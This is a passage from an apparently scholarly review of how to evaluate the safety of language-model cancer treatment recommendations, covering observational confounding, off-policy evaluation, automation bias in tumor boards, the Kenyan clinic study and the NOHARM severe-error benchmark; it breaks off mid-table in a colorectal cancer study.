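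Comparing patients with the same liver function removes the false effect here, but only if the records describe liver function correctly. If a random fifth of each group is recorded in the wrong row, adjustment reduces the ratio from 1.86 to about 1.57, not to 1. In the Korean results, the hazard ratios with ChatGPT also moved closer to 1 after weighting, from 2.271 to 1.513 for advanced disease and from 0.626 to 0.847 for early disease. Recorded features therefore explain much of the association. Unrecorded ones, such as frailty, other illnesses and the exact position of the tumor, could explain the rest, and could also be hiding a real benefit or harm.

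Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only patients who had survived for a year after starting treatment, and the pattern remained. This guards against one kind of bias, but it is a poor test of safety because it leaves out anyone the treatment killed in the first year. They also compared patients who had received the same treatment. Those for whom a model had recommended it did not consistently live longer than is usual with that treatment, and in some groups they did worse. This would be surprising if the models were good at identifying which patients benefit from each treatment.

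A more basic problem is that comparing matched and unmatched patients doesn't show how following ChatGPT's advice would have changed outcomes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates decisions that would match an algorithm's recommendation anyway from those that the recommendation changes. The 4,235 matched patients got the treatment ChatGPT recommended without its help, so its advice could have made a difference only for the other 9,379. Nobody knows how those patients would have fared on the treatment it recommended.

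Those 9,379 recommendations included best supportive care for 33 patients with early-stage cancer whose surgeons had operated to remove it. If the surgeons were right, following ChatGPT would have deprived these patients of a chance of cure. Because they were only 33 of 4,064 early-stage patients, a hazard ratio can be favorable, or an average grade high, even if these recommendations were harmful.

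Comparing survival by how closely treatment matched a program's recommendations can mislead, as a study of sepsis treatment shows. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined a program that had learned to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Patients were more likely to survive the closer their doses came to the program's, but the same pattern appeared for a policy of random doses and for a policy of never treating anyone, mainly because doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared survival by agreement with Watson in 175 patients, and a difference between such groups could also reflect how sick the patients were rather than the quality of Watson's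 recommendations.

### Estimating the results of advice nobody followed

A better approach starts from the *target trial*, the randomized trial that researchers would run if they could. This one would randomly assign each new patient to either the treatment the model recommends or the one doctors choose. Researchers write the trial's protocol and then imitate it with existing records. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* lists seven things to fix in advance: who is eligible, the treatment strategies, how patients are assigned to them, when follow-up starts, the outcomes, the effect to estimate and the analysis. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) adapts the idea to models that recommend treatment. The model should address one decision at a definite moment and use only information available before then. If the decision is whether to operate, for example, the model can't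 be given a pathology report that came from that operation.

The starting point matters because of *immortal time*. A patient who has surgery three months after diagnosis must have survived those three months, so crediting them to surgery makes it look protective. *Target trial emulation to evaluate the effect of immune-related adverse events* shows the same problem in advanced urothelial (usually bladder) cancer. Patients who had immune side effects from immunotherapy seemed to do better, but they had to live long enough to develop them. Once the analysis avoided immortal time, the association was no longer significant.

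Researchers can then estimate how patients would have done under the model's *policy*, meaning its rule for choosing a treatment from a patient's features. Statisticians call this *off-policy evaluation*. The simplest version uses only patients who happened to receive what the model recommends and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[A_i = \pi(X_i)]}{P(A_i \mid X_i)}\, Y_i$$

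Here $X_i$ is the recorded data on patient $i$, $A_i$ is the treatment the patient received, and $\pi(X_i)$ is the treatment the model recommends. $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the two treatments match and 0 if they don't. $P(A_i \mid X_i)$ is the probability that doctors give treatment $A_i$ to a patient with the same recorded data, and $Y_i$ is the outcome, for instance 1 if the patient is alive after a year and 0 otherwise.

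In the invented example above, patients with good liver function had a 20% chance of matching, so each match counts as five patients, while those with poor liver function had an 80% chance, so each match counts as 1.25. The 16 matched survivors with good liver function count as 80, and the 32 with poor liver function count as 40. That makes 120 survivors out of 200 patients, or 60% survival under the model's policy. Actual survival was also 60%, so the weighted estimate correctly shows no effect. Without weighting, the estimate would have been 48%, the survival rate among matched patients.

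The formula works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and no statistical test can confirm that they do. As a partial remedy, *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) proposes showing specialists carefully chosen pairs of patients who received different treatments and asking why the treatments differed. If a surgeon explained that one of two apparently identical liver tumors lay against a major vessel, researchers would learn that their records were missing the tumor's position relative to major vessels.

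The formula also requires that doctors sometimes gave each recommended treatment to patients of that kind. This is the more serious limitation for safety, because doctors almost never choose the most dangerous treatments. Suppose a model recommends full-dose cisplatin for everyone with severe kidney disease, as it did for Ruth. If no such patient received it, none of their treatments match the recommendation. The basic formula would then count them all as dead if $Y$ records survival and all as alive if $Y$ records deaths. Versions that rescale the weights leave these patients out. Either way, we can't learn from the records what the drug would have done to them.

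*APRIL* (Mandyam and Limaye, 2025) proposes filling gaps in outcome data with language models' predictions of how a patient would have responded to another treatment. This could be useful for planning research, but it is risky as a safety test because a model that wrongly recommends a drug may also wrongly predict that the drug will work.

Matches also become rare when treatment involves several decisions. If a third of patients matched at each of four decisions, only about one in 81 would match throughout. In the sepsis study, Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly what the program advised, and these patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care. In one version of the estimate, never treating anyone ranked above every other policy because the patients doctors had left untreated were less ill to begin with.

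*CaMeWM* (2026) avoids some of these problems by evaluating a cancer treatment planner that could choose only treatments similar patients had a reasonable chance of receiving. In 79 patients, the planner's policy had an estimated survival gain of 9.6 weeks (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 18.1). After weighting, the data carried about as much information as 37 patients would. The paper describes the result as a retrospective signal, not evidence that the planner benefits patients.

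The formula also works only if researchers can compare the recommendations with the records. For this reason, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) has a language model choose from a fixed list of actions. Researchers would first have to reduce a two-page plan like Ruth's to a few categories, which could leave out a dangerous dose.

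### How well records reproduce real trials

Researchers can test these methods on questions that randomized trials have already answered. *Trastuzumab in early curative breast cancer* (Voelskow, Garcia-Albeniz and colleagues, 2025) used Swedish registers to imitate two trials of adding the drug trastuzumab to chemotherapy. The risk ratio for relapse or death within five years was 0.54, close to the trials' hazard ratio of 0.48. For death alone, the drug seemed to save far more lives in the registers (0.29) than in the trials (0.67). Doctors may have caused this gap by withholding the drug from frail women, though differences in how the studies handled women who switched treatment could also have contributed.

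Larger comparisons also give mixed results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations, 19 of them in oncology, with the real trials. Their results had a correlation of 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 emulations that copied their trial most closely. Agreement was worse for treatments whose effects took time to appear, which is a concern for cancer.

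In *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020) used a less careful method and got worse results. They repeated the comparisons from 141 cancer trials using data from a large American registry that doesn't record performance status or laboratory results. Of the 92 trials that had found no significant difference in survival, 59 had a significant difference in the registry data, even after weighting. A registry can have so many patients that even a small bias produces a statistically significant difference, so the very low p-values in the Korean study are not evidence against confounding.

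### A genomic test instead of a long wait

After surgery for early breast cancer that is hormone-sensitive and HER2-negative, most patients take hormone therapy, and some also need chemotherapy. The Oncotype DX laboratory test helps doctors decide who needs chemotherapy, years before the outcome is known, by measuring the activity of a set of genes in the tumor. A high score means a higher risk that the cancer will return and a greater expected benefit from chemotherapy.

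*Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making* (Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with clinicians before and after they learned the score. The comparison included 607 patients from a university hospital in Naples and 237 from a study at several Italian hospitals. GPT-4o received each patient's age, menopausal status, type of surgery and pathology results, but no information about other illnesses.

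| | Naples | Several hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the test (kappa) | 68% (0.381) | 70% (0.401) |
| Agreement after the test (kappa) | 93% (0.814) | 90% (0.741) |
| Chemotherapy before: clinicians / GPT-4o | 58% / 38% | 54% / 43% |
| Chemotherapy after: clinicians / GPT-4o | 24% / 24% | 28% / 25% |

Once they had the test scores, the clinicians in Naples dropped chemotherapy for a net third of their patients. A study that stopped before the test would have counted GPT-4o's reluctance to recommend chemotherapy as a fault. The clinicians' earlier judgment would therefore have been a poor standard of safety, as critics of concordance predict.

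For 37.3% of the Naples patients with high scores, GPT-4o changed its advice after the test and the clinicians kept theirs. Most of these changes were presumably from hormone therapy alone to chemotherapy, so before the test GPT-4o tended to miss patients who needed more treatment, whereas the clinicians tended to overtreat. Undertreatment is probably the more dangerous mistake, since it can let the cancer return.

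The high agreement after the test is less impressive than it looks, because the clinicians and GPT-4o were both given the same test score, and guidelines tie treatment largely to that score. The study doesn't compare GPT-4o with a simple cut-off rule, which might have agreed with the clinicians about as often.

The test has an important advantage over survival records as a standard for judging advice, because it measures the tumor before drug treatment begins and a doctor's later choice can't distort it. It estimates how the cancer is likely to behave and whether chemotherapy is likely to help. It can't show whether a woman's heart would tolerate the drugs, whether the dose is right or whether she would accept the side effects for a small gain. The score is also only a probability, and some patients with low scores relapse. Buonaiuto and colleagues did not track patients' long-term outcomes,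 so their study can't show whose advice would have led to better ones.

### Which outcomes reveal harm

Survival matters most to many patients, but it takes a long time to measure and is an unreliable sign of whether a treatment decision was good. *medR* (2026), a study of treatment policies in intensive care, points out that a strong patient can survive a bad decision and a very sick one can die despite excellent care. In cancer, later treatments also make it harder to isolate the effect of the first. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to a model and outcomes that mean more to patients, such as death.

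| Outcome | How soon it would reveal harm | How clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Weeks for a fatal drug error, years for a lost chance of cure | The harm is certain, but its cause often isn't |
| Toxicity (side effects) | Usually days to months, sometimes years | Clear for a wrong drug or dose, but blind to undertreatment |
| Treatment delay | Weeks | Easy to measure, but some delays are justified |
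| Unplanned admission | Days to months | Easy to count, but with many possible causes |

No single outcome measure is enough to show that a recommendation was safe. If a model gave Ruth too much cisplatin, kidney damage and an emergency admission might follow within days. If it wrongly recommended palliative treatment instead of surgery, she might have fewer side effects and admissions in the first few months than after an operation, so both measures would make the worse plan look safer. Treatment delay is also ambiguous, because a necessary biopsy takes time.

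Relapse is a useful compromise as an outcome measure for treatments meant to cure. In the trastuzumab trials that Voelskow and colleagues used as their benchmark, 92.0% of women who received the drug were alive and free of cancer after five years, compared with 84.5% of those who did not. Overall survival was 96.3% and 94.5%. A new trial would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in cancer-free survival, and about 2,100 to detect the difference in overall survival. A trial of AI recommendations could therefore track serious side effects from the first week and relapse over the following years, and use survival to check that an early advantage lasts. Random assignment would be necessary to attribute a difference to the advice, whether the model's plan was followed directly or a clinician reviewed it first.

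## Whether review by clinicians catches unsafe advice

A hospital can give a language model's treatment plan to the tumor board as one more opinion, which the board is free to ignore. If the specialists discard the bad suggestions and keep the good ones, even a model that is often wrong could make patients safer.

Tumor boards seem well suited to catching unsafe advice. Ruth's medical oncologist would probably stop a full dose of cisplatin for a patient with severe kidney disease, and her surgeon would probably object to a plan that left out a possible operation. The program might also flag something the specialists had missed. In *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026), Puneeth Indurlal of the American Oncology Network says that AI can help a clinician find the key detail in hundreds of pages of hospital notes. He and the other panelists agreed that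 it should assist clinicians, not replace them.

Several reviewers help most when they miss different errors. Suppose each of six specialists has a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous error. If each notices errors independently of the others, all six will miss it only about 1.6% of the time ($0.5^6$). But if the case summary leaves out Ruth's kidney results, nobody at the meeting can see that the cisplatin is dangerous. If a fifth of errors are invisible in this way, the board will miss about 21% of all errors, and adding more specialists will hardly help.

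### What official guidance assumes

In October 2025, the European oncology society ESMO published ELCAP, its guidance on language models. According to Healthcare in Europe's *New 3-tier framework sets safety standards for LLMs in oncology*, a 20-member panel agreed on 23 statements covering tools for patients, tools for clinicians and systems that run in the background of a hospital's records. For clinicians' tools, which include programs that advise tumor boards, ELCAP calls for formal validation, openness about their limits and explicit human accountability for clinical decisions. It covers only models that work under human oversight and leaves agents that act on their own to future guidance.

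Holding a clinician accountable for a mistake doesn't guarantee that they will notice it in time. ELCAP also warns that gaps in the records can make a model's answers misleading. A reviewer who sees only those records may be misled too.

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the advice partly determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that recommends treatments to health professionals can be exempt if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions to say that it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically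 appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

The reasons a language model gives for its advice may be wrong. In their study of breast cancer plans, de Almeida and colleagues found incorrect justifications and made-up references. They warn that false justifications and overconfident wording can make an answer look more reliable than it is. Retrieval makes checking easier because the clinician can open the guideline passage that the model received, but the clinician still has to confirm that the passage applies to the patient.

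Boards often lack the time for that. One of GPT-5-Thinking's answers from the Split study is roughly 1,000 words long and would take about four minutes to read, which is longer than the average discussion in the British meetings described earlier. A board could ask for shorter answers, but they would contain less of the reasoning that the specialists are supposed to check.

The European Union regulates software intended to guide treatment as a medical device even when a clinician reviews its advice, with stricter requirements where a wrong decision could do more harm. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, and mentions automation bias. As of late 2026, the oversight requirement did not yet apply to medical devices. The original law set a date of August 2027.

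### A board that decided before seeing the advice

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It is the main threat to supervised use because a clinician who trusts the program too much may approve errors she is supposed to catch.

Buhr and colleagues limited this risk in their study of 17 patients with head and neck cancer. Before each meeting in Mainz, Germany, they gave the patients' registration forms to two small models, Gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b. The board members didn't know which patients were in the study, and they discussed each case and reached a decision as usual. They saw the models' advice only after deciding, and then considered whether to change their recommendation. They changed one of the 17 recommendations (6%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%), adding a follow-up examination for the neglected CT finding.

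Deciding before seeing the model's advice helps because the board would have to overturn a decision that several specialists had just argued for in order to follow bad advice. If the board saw the advice first, the discussion might start from the model's plan, and members might look for reasons to accept it or never raise an option it had left out.

Deciding before seeing the models' advice can also make a board too reluctant to change its mind, as Buhr and colleagues acknowledge. Individual members said the answers could improve the board's decision in 30% of their ratings for Gemma and 23% for gpt-oss, but the board changed only one recommendation. This may be partly because the ethics committee allowed changes only when a model had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged. When the board decides first, the advice also can't save the specialists time, because they still have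 to hold the full discussion.

When the researchers asked directly about hazards, members flagged potentially hazardous information in 25 of 93 ratings of Gemma's answers (27%) and 14 of 83 ratings of gpt-oss's (17%). But the study had no independent list of the models' errors, so it can't show how many the members missed. The question about hazards also might not come up in an ordinary meeting.

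Some of the errors in Mainz were probably easy to spot. The models invented the word "pulmocarcinoma" and mistook a biopsy for surgery to remove the tumor. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes like these, but its remaining errors might be harder to notice, particularly if the board had come to trust it after months of good advice.

ESMO's *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions* reports two other tumor board studies in which AI support was associated with fewer errors and more agreement between professionals. The reduction in errors is more important, since agreement could rise simply because everyone followed the same suggestion, whether or not it was right.

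Hospitals are starting to use such tools in live meetings. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025), Oxford's hospitals planned to try TrustedMDT inside Microsoft Teams. Such a pilot could record whether the specialists formed a view before seeing the system's advice.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The most direct test would be to give oncologists treatment plans with deliberate errors and count how many they accept. Researchers have done this kind of experiment mainly in other areas of medicine.

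*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
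|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These percentages can't be applied to tumor boards, because classifying an image alone is very different from discussing a treatment plan with colleagues, but they do show that expertise by itself is not enough protection.

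Other studies found smaller effects. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious disease consultations, cites one in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic program in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the program's wrong one in 6% of cases. The two studies' tasks and ways of counting were too different for a fair comparison, though the lower figure fits the idea that deciding before seeing the program's answer offers some protection.

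These programs were not language models, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when a language model was wrong. According to the article, automation bias can also make people fail to act because the program didn't prompt them. In Ruth's case, the board might correctly approve every drug in a plan without noticing that the plan never mentions surgery.

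One team, which includes oncologists, builds prediction tools for head and neck cancer. In *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), its leader reports that clinicians unconditionally trusted a healthcare "digital twin", a computer model of a patient, in cases where the team knew some of its predictions were wrong. One team's anecdote can't show how common such trust is.

Measured automation bias also depends on who decides which advice was wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people graded medical images with AI help. Under the original answer key, they over-relied on the AI in 15.6% of cases. The figure fell to 7.8% when the researchers excluded ambiguous images and used answers from an independent panel of radiologists. In all the remaining failures, people had accepted the AI's failure to spot disease, but the AI made no false alarms on the images that were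 kept, so people had none to accept.

This problem would be worse in cancer treatment, where tumor boards often disagree. If an oncologist gives up her own plan for the model's, one expert might call it automation bias and another a sensible change of mind. An experiment should therefore use errors that almost any specialist would recognize, such as recommending a contraindicated drug.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

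*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined a tool used in routine primary care in Kenya. The tool was built into the medical records of 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. After writing their notes, they could press a button to send them to GPT-4o for feedback, which they were free to ignore. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these visits.

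The panel judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations, 37 of them major safety concerns. The clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases (22%) and partly in 42 (37%), and did not act on it in the other 48. Clinician review therefore stopped fewer than half of the harmful recommendations. The clinicians had written their own notes first, so doing that isn't a complete safeguard.

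The advice also corrected mistakes. It fully or partly removed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits. Whether a supervised program makes care safer overall depends on both effects:

$$\Delta = e\,a - m\,u$$

$e$ is the share of patients for whom the program gives harmful advice, and $a$ is the share of that advice that clinicians adopt. $m$ is the share of patients for whom the program could correct a clinician's mistake, and $u$ is the share of those corrections that clinicians accept. A negative $\Delta$ means the program removes more risks than it adds. In Kenya, harmful advice entered the final notes in 67 of the 1,469 visits (4.6%) and good advice reduced a risk in 118 (8.0%), so $\Delta$ was about −3.5 percentage points.

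By this count the tool did more good than harm, even though the clinicians were poor at catching its unsafe advice. But the count treats all risks as equal. A cancer program that prevented eight minor side effects and caused four patients to lose a chance of cure would have a similar score but be much worse for patients.

Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice. This is reassuring for the clinics, where respiratory complaints were the most common reason for a visit. It is weaker evidence of safety in cancer care, where the harm from a missed treatment may take years to appear. The panel also judged that 99% of the responses followed local guidelines, so some potentially harmful responses must have followed them too.

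A tumor board should catch more unsafe advice than a clinical officer working alone, but not every hospital has one. Hospitals without cancer specialists, like the one in Mongolia that used Watson, could benefit most from AI recommendations but are also the least able to catch unsafe ones.

The tool's design may also matter. Cancerworld describes a different version of Penda's tool, developed with OpenAI, that shows a green, yellow or red light at decision points. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

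### When clinicians ignore good advice

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting advice that would have helped. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. The cases came from a new safety benchmark based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists in ten fields, none of them oncology. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers varied the order.

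The physicians wrote higher-scoring plans when they had access to AI. The score rewarded actions that specialists considered appropriate and penalized harmful ones, with more weight on actions that could prevent or cause severe harm. But the physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Some didn't use the AI, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case.

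Wu and colleagues read the chats and found that the physicians had left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's answers. The physicians and the model had evidently missed different things, which supports combining them.

Some of these omissions may not matter. The automated scorer was strict about actions a plan implied but didn't state, and a physician might leave out routine advice she would give anyway. The study also used written cases, so no patient's treatment changed. It measured the overall quality of the plans, not how often physicians accepted a dangerous suggestion, so it can't show that their review was a reliable safeguard.

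The results from Kenya and the United States suggest that simply warning clinicians to distrust AI is not enough. More distrust would reduce how often they adopt harmful advice, $a$, but probably also how often they adopt useful corrections, $u$. A better reviewer would become more suspicious specifically when the advice was wrong, which requires information that the model lacks or time to check its claims.

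Another AI model could do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues had models review one another's answers and found that this could reduce potential harm, particularly when the models came from different companies and a strong one did the final review. This would cost less than asking another specialist, but two models given the same incomplete file can still miss the same danger.

### Studies in progress

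A randomized trial at Sun Yat-sen Memorial Hospital in Guangzhou, China, is testing AI assistance for cancer treatment reports. Sun Yat-sen University's registry entry, *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT* (NCT07504367), lists 60 participants: 40 junior doctors and the 20 patients whose cases they will use. The doctors are aged 25 to 33 and have three to five years of experience. The patients have breast, lung, liver, stomach, colon or rectal cancer.

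One group of doctors will write reports with help from a language model, which will receive the case without the board's opinion. The other group will use ordinary sources such as Google, journal articles and textbooks. Three clinical experts will score the reports on a standard rating scale, and the researchers will compare how efficiently the doctors write them. Sun Yat-Sen Memorial Hospital began the trial in January 2026 and expected to finish it on December 31, 2026. Its registry entry listed it as still recruiting.

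Random assignment makes this trial a good test of whether AI helps junior doctors write better reports. It won't show whether patients live longer or suffer less, because it compares reports rather than treatments. It also won't show how well an experienced board catches unsafe advice. The researchers could learn something about automation bias if they kept the model's original answers and counted how many of its errors reached the doctors' reports.

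Assistance Publique - Hôpitaux de Paris is running a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations* (BEACON, NCT07739121), which uses 100 invented cases of breast, lung, urological, digestive and gynecological cancer. Eight boards will take part, with two independent boards assessing each case. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, will answer each case five times without web access or retrieval.

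BEACON divides each plan into the aim of treatment, surgery, radiotherapy, drugs, and further tests. In each area, two plans get 2 points if they choose the same options, 1 if they share at least one, and 0 if they share none. One main outcome is how closely each model agrees with each board, compared with how closely the two boards agree with each other. This is fairer than expecting a model to match a single board every time. A second main outcome is the share of recommendations that could cause serious harm. Independent experts will review the disagreements without knowing the source of each recommendation. The study started in May 2026 and is due to finish in March 2027. It was still recruiting when the hospitals updated the entry in October.

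The boards and the models will work separately, so BEACON can compare their errors but can't show whether a board would catch a model's errors. It uses invented patients, so it can't measure outcomes. Assistance Publique - Hôpitaux de Paris also excludes incomplete or ambiguous cases and questions that current guidelines can't resolve. A low rate of harmful advice would therefore be weak evidence of safety for the patients for whom a board's judgment matters most.

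A third registered study, at Guangdong Provincial People's Hospital, addresses supervision more directly. According to its Clinical Trials Finder entry (NCT07626736), it examines the effect of AI on clinicians' treatment plans. It covers patients with non-small cell lung cancer beyond stage I whose board has decided that they need drug treatment, but excludes anyone with missing data. Its results will be most useful if the researchers report separately how often the AI changed a bad plan into a good one and how often it changed a good plan into a bad one.

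Researchers could test supervision directly by giving real tumor boards a set of old cases with plans from the model. Some plans would contain a planted error, such as a dangerous dose or a missing operation, and others a useful correction to the original decision. Researchers would randomly choose whether the board saw the plan before or after making its own decision, then count the errors it accepted and the corrections it ignored. Because the cases would be old, a missed error would not put any patient at risk.

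## How often serious errors occur and how many cases it takes to know

A tumor board has more errors to catch when the model gives dangerous advice more often. People who consider these tools safe tend to cite high average scores, such as GPT-5-Thinking's 4.90 out of 5 in Split, while doubters cite the rare plans that could kill someone. Both can be right, because a model with a high average score can still produce a few dangerous plans. Settling the argument requires counting serious errors across enough cases to estimate their rate reliably.

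### The NOHARM benchmark

The most detailed count of serious errors comes from outside oncology. NOHARM, the benchmark Wu and colleagues used to test physicians with and without AI, has 1,100 consultation tasks. The tasks are built from 100 real cases that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties.

For each case, eight language models proposed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test, prescribing a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. A physician merged similar actions, which left 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings. A high rating means the patient needs the action and could come to harm without it, while a low rating means the action itself could do harm. Ratings at either end of the scale indicate severe harm.

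A model makes a severe error if it recommends something that could severely harm the patient or leaves out something the patient needs to avoid severe harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated the harm as severe, and otherwise it counted as moderate or mild. This rule lowers the rate of severe errors, though the automated scorer raises it by being strict about actions the model doesn't state.

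Responses had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% of tasks for the best model and 24.6% for the worst. An earlier version of the study, which tested 31 models on the 100 original cases, found a narrower range.

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 1,100, from 100 cases |
| Potential for severe harm, best model | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Potential for severe harm, worst model | 22.2% | 24.6% |
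| Potential for severe harm from doing nothing | About 29% | 37% |
| Share of severe errors that were omissions | 76.6% | Over 80% |

In the earlier version, the best five models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, each made 12 to 15 severe errors across the 100 cases. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini each made about 40, more than the 29 that came from doing nothing, though their errors fell in fewer cases. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the finding that other tests were a poor guide to safety probably still matters. Even the two general AI benchmarks that best tracked safety accounted for less than half of the variation between models.

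The earlier version gives the worst model's rate as 22.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 21.6% to 22.8%. That interval is narrow because it reflects repeated runs on the same 100 cases and doesn't account for whether another 100 would have been easier or harder. If we treat the result as 22 cases out of 100, the interval for new patients is about 14% to 31%.

Having 1,100 tasks helps less than one might expect, since a model that fails on one task tends to fail on others from the same case. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if the tasks are unrelated and 1 if they all give the same result. With $n$ tasks in groups of $m$, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information is

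$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between tasks within the same case. With 11 tasks per case, the 1,100 tasks therefore provide only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent tasks. The best model's serious error rate was 2.9%, but with so little independent data, the rate in new patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

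Oncology isn't one of NOHARM's ten specialties, although one of the printed examples is a patient with melanoma who is taking nivolumab. Hematology, which covers blood cancers, is included, but the paper's main text gives no harm rates by specialty. Even if it did, ten cases would be too few, because a model that made no severe errors in ten independent cases could still have a true severe-error rate of about 26%. The questions also came from outpatient care and were mostly not urgent, so NOHARM's rates can't be applied to tumor boards.

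### Harm from what the answer leaves out

A reviewer who marks only the dangerous statements in an answer will miss all the omissions, which make up more than four-fifths of the severe errors in NOHARM. For example, the do-nothing baseline only offers reassurance, so the reviewer would find no dangerous drug or operation to mark, even though the baseline could lead to severe harm in 37% of tasks.

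To find an omission, the scorer needs a list of what the answer should contain. NOHARM's ratings provide one, but it could have gaps. If none of the eight models suggested a necessary test and no physician added it, no model would lose marks for leaving it out.

The benchmark's design also explains part of the high share of omissions. In the earlier version, Wu and colleagues included a program that picked options at random, and 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions. The models' share was clearly higher, at 76.6%, so they did tend to omit actions, but less than that figure alone suggests. The most complete system was LiSA 1.0, a medical search tool from the company AMBOSS. It recommended every highly appropriate action in 67.1% of cases and missed at least one in the other third.

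Making a model more cautious can increase this kind of harm. Wu and colleagues tested two prompts. One told models to avoid harm at all costs and to give no more than five recommendations unless necessary, and the other told them to maximize benefit and minimize harm. GPT-5 recommended relatively little to begin with, and its safety score improved when the prompt led it to recommend more. Gemini 2.5 Flash already recommended a lot, and its safety score fell when it recommended even more.

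In cancer studies, models often err toward overtreatment instead. Yim and colleagues found that models tended to suggest more steps and more aggressive treatment than the board. In one case, the board thought lymphoma was unlikely and planned to use MRI scans to monitor the patient, who had no symptoms, while Google's Gemma described a lymphoma that had resisted treatment and spread to the central nervous system. In *When AI joins the table*, a study of soft tissue sarcoma, a model wrongly assumed that a patient had already had surgery and recommended postoperative radiation.

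Timing may explain the difference. Primary care doctors often ask a question before the important tests are done, so there is a lot a model can leave out. By the time a board discusses a patient, doctors have usually done most of the tests, and a model has more opportunity to recommend too much. NOHARM is good evidence that a safety study must look for omissions, but weak evidence that omissions cause 80% of the severe harm in cancer care.

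### Harmful plans for 300 patients with colorectal cancer

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* is one of the few oncology studies to count harmful plans in a few hundred real cases. It covers 300 patients whom a board at Baskent University in Ankara, Turkey, discussed between 2022 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 received the US National Cancer Institute's colorectal treatment guidelines with each case, but MedGemma, a smaller medical model from Google run on the researchers' own workstation, did not. The study therefore can't show how much of the difference between the models' results came from the guidelines.

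Two senior board members rated each plan. They called a plan "harmful" if a doctor following it would create a plausible risk of clinically meaningful harm, and "potentially risky" if it could delay or worsen treatment. The researchers ran MedGemma at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

| Model | Harmful | Potentially risky | Safe | Exact agreement with the board | Weighted kappa |
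|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 7 (2.3%) | 42 (14.0%) | 251 (83.7%) | 85.0% | 0.792 |
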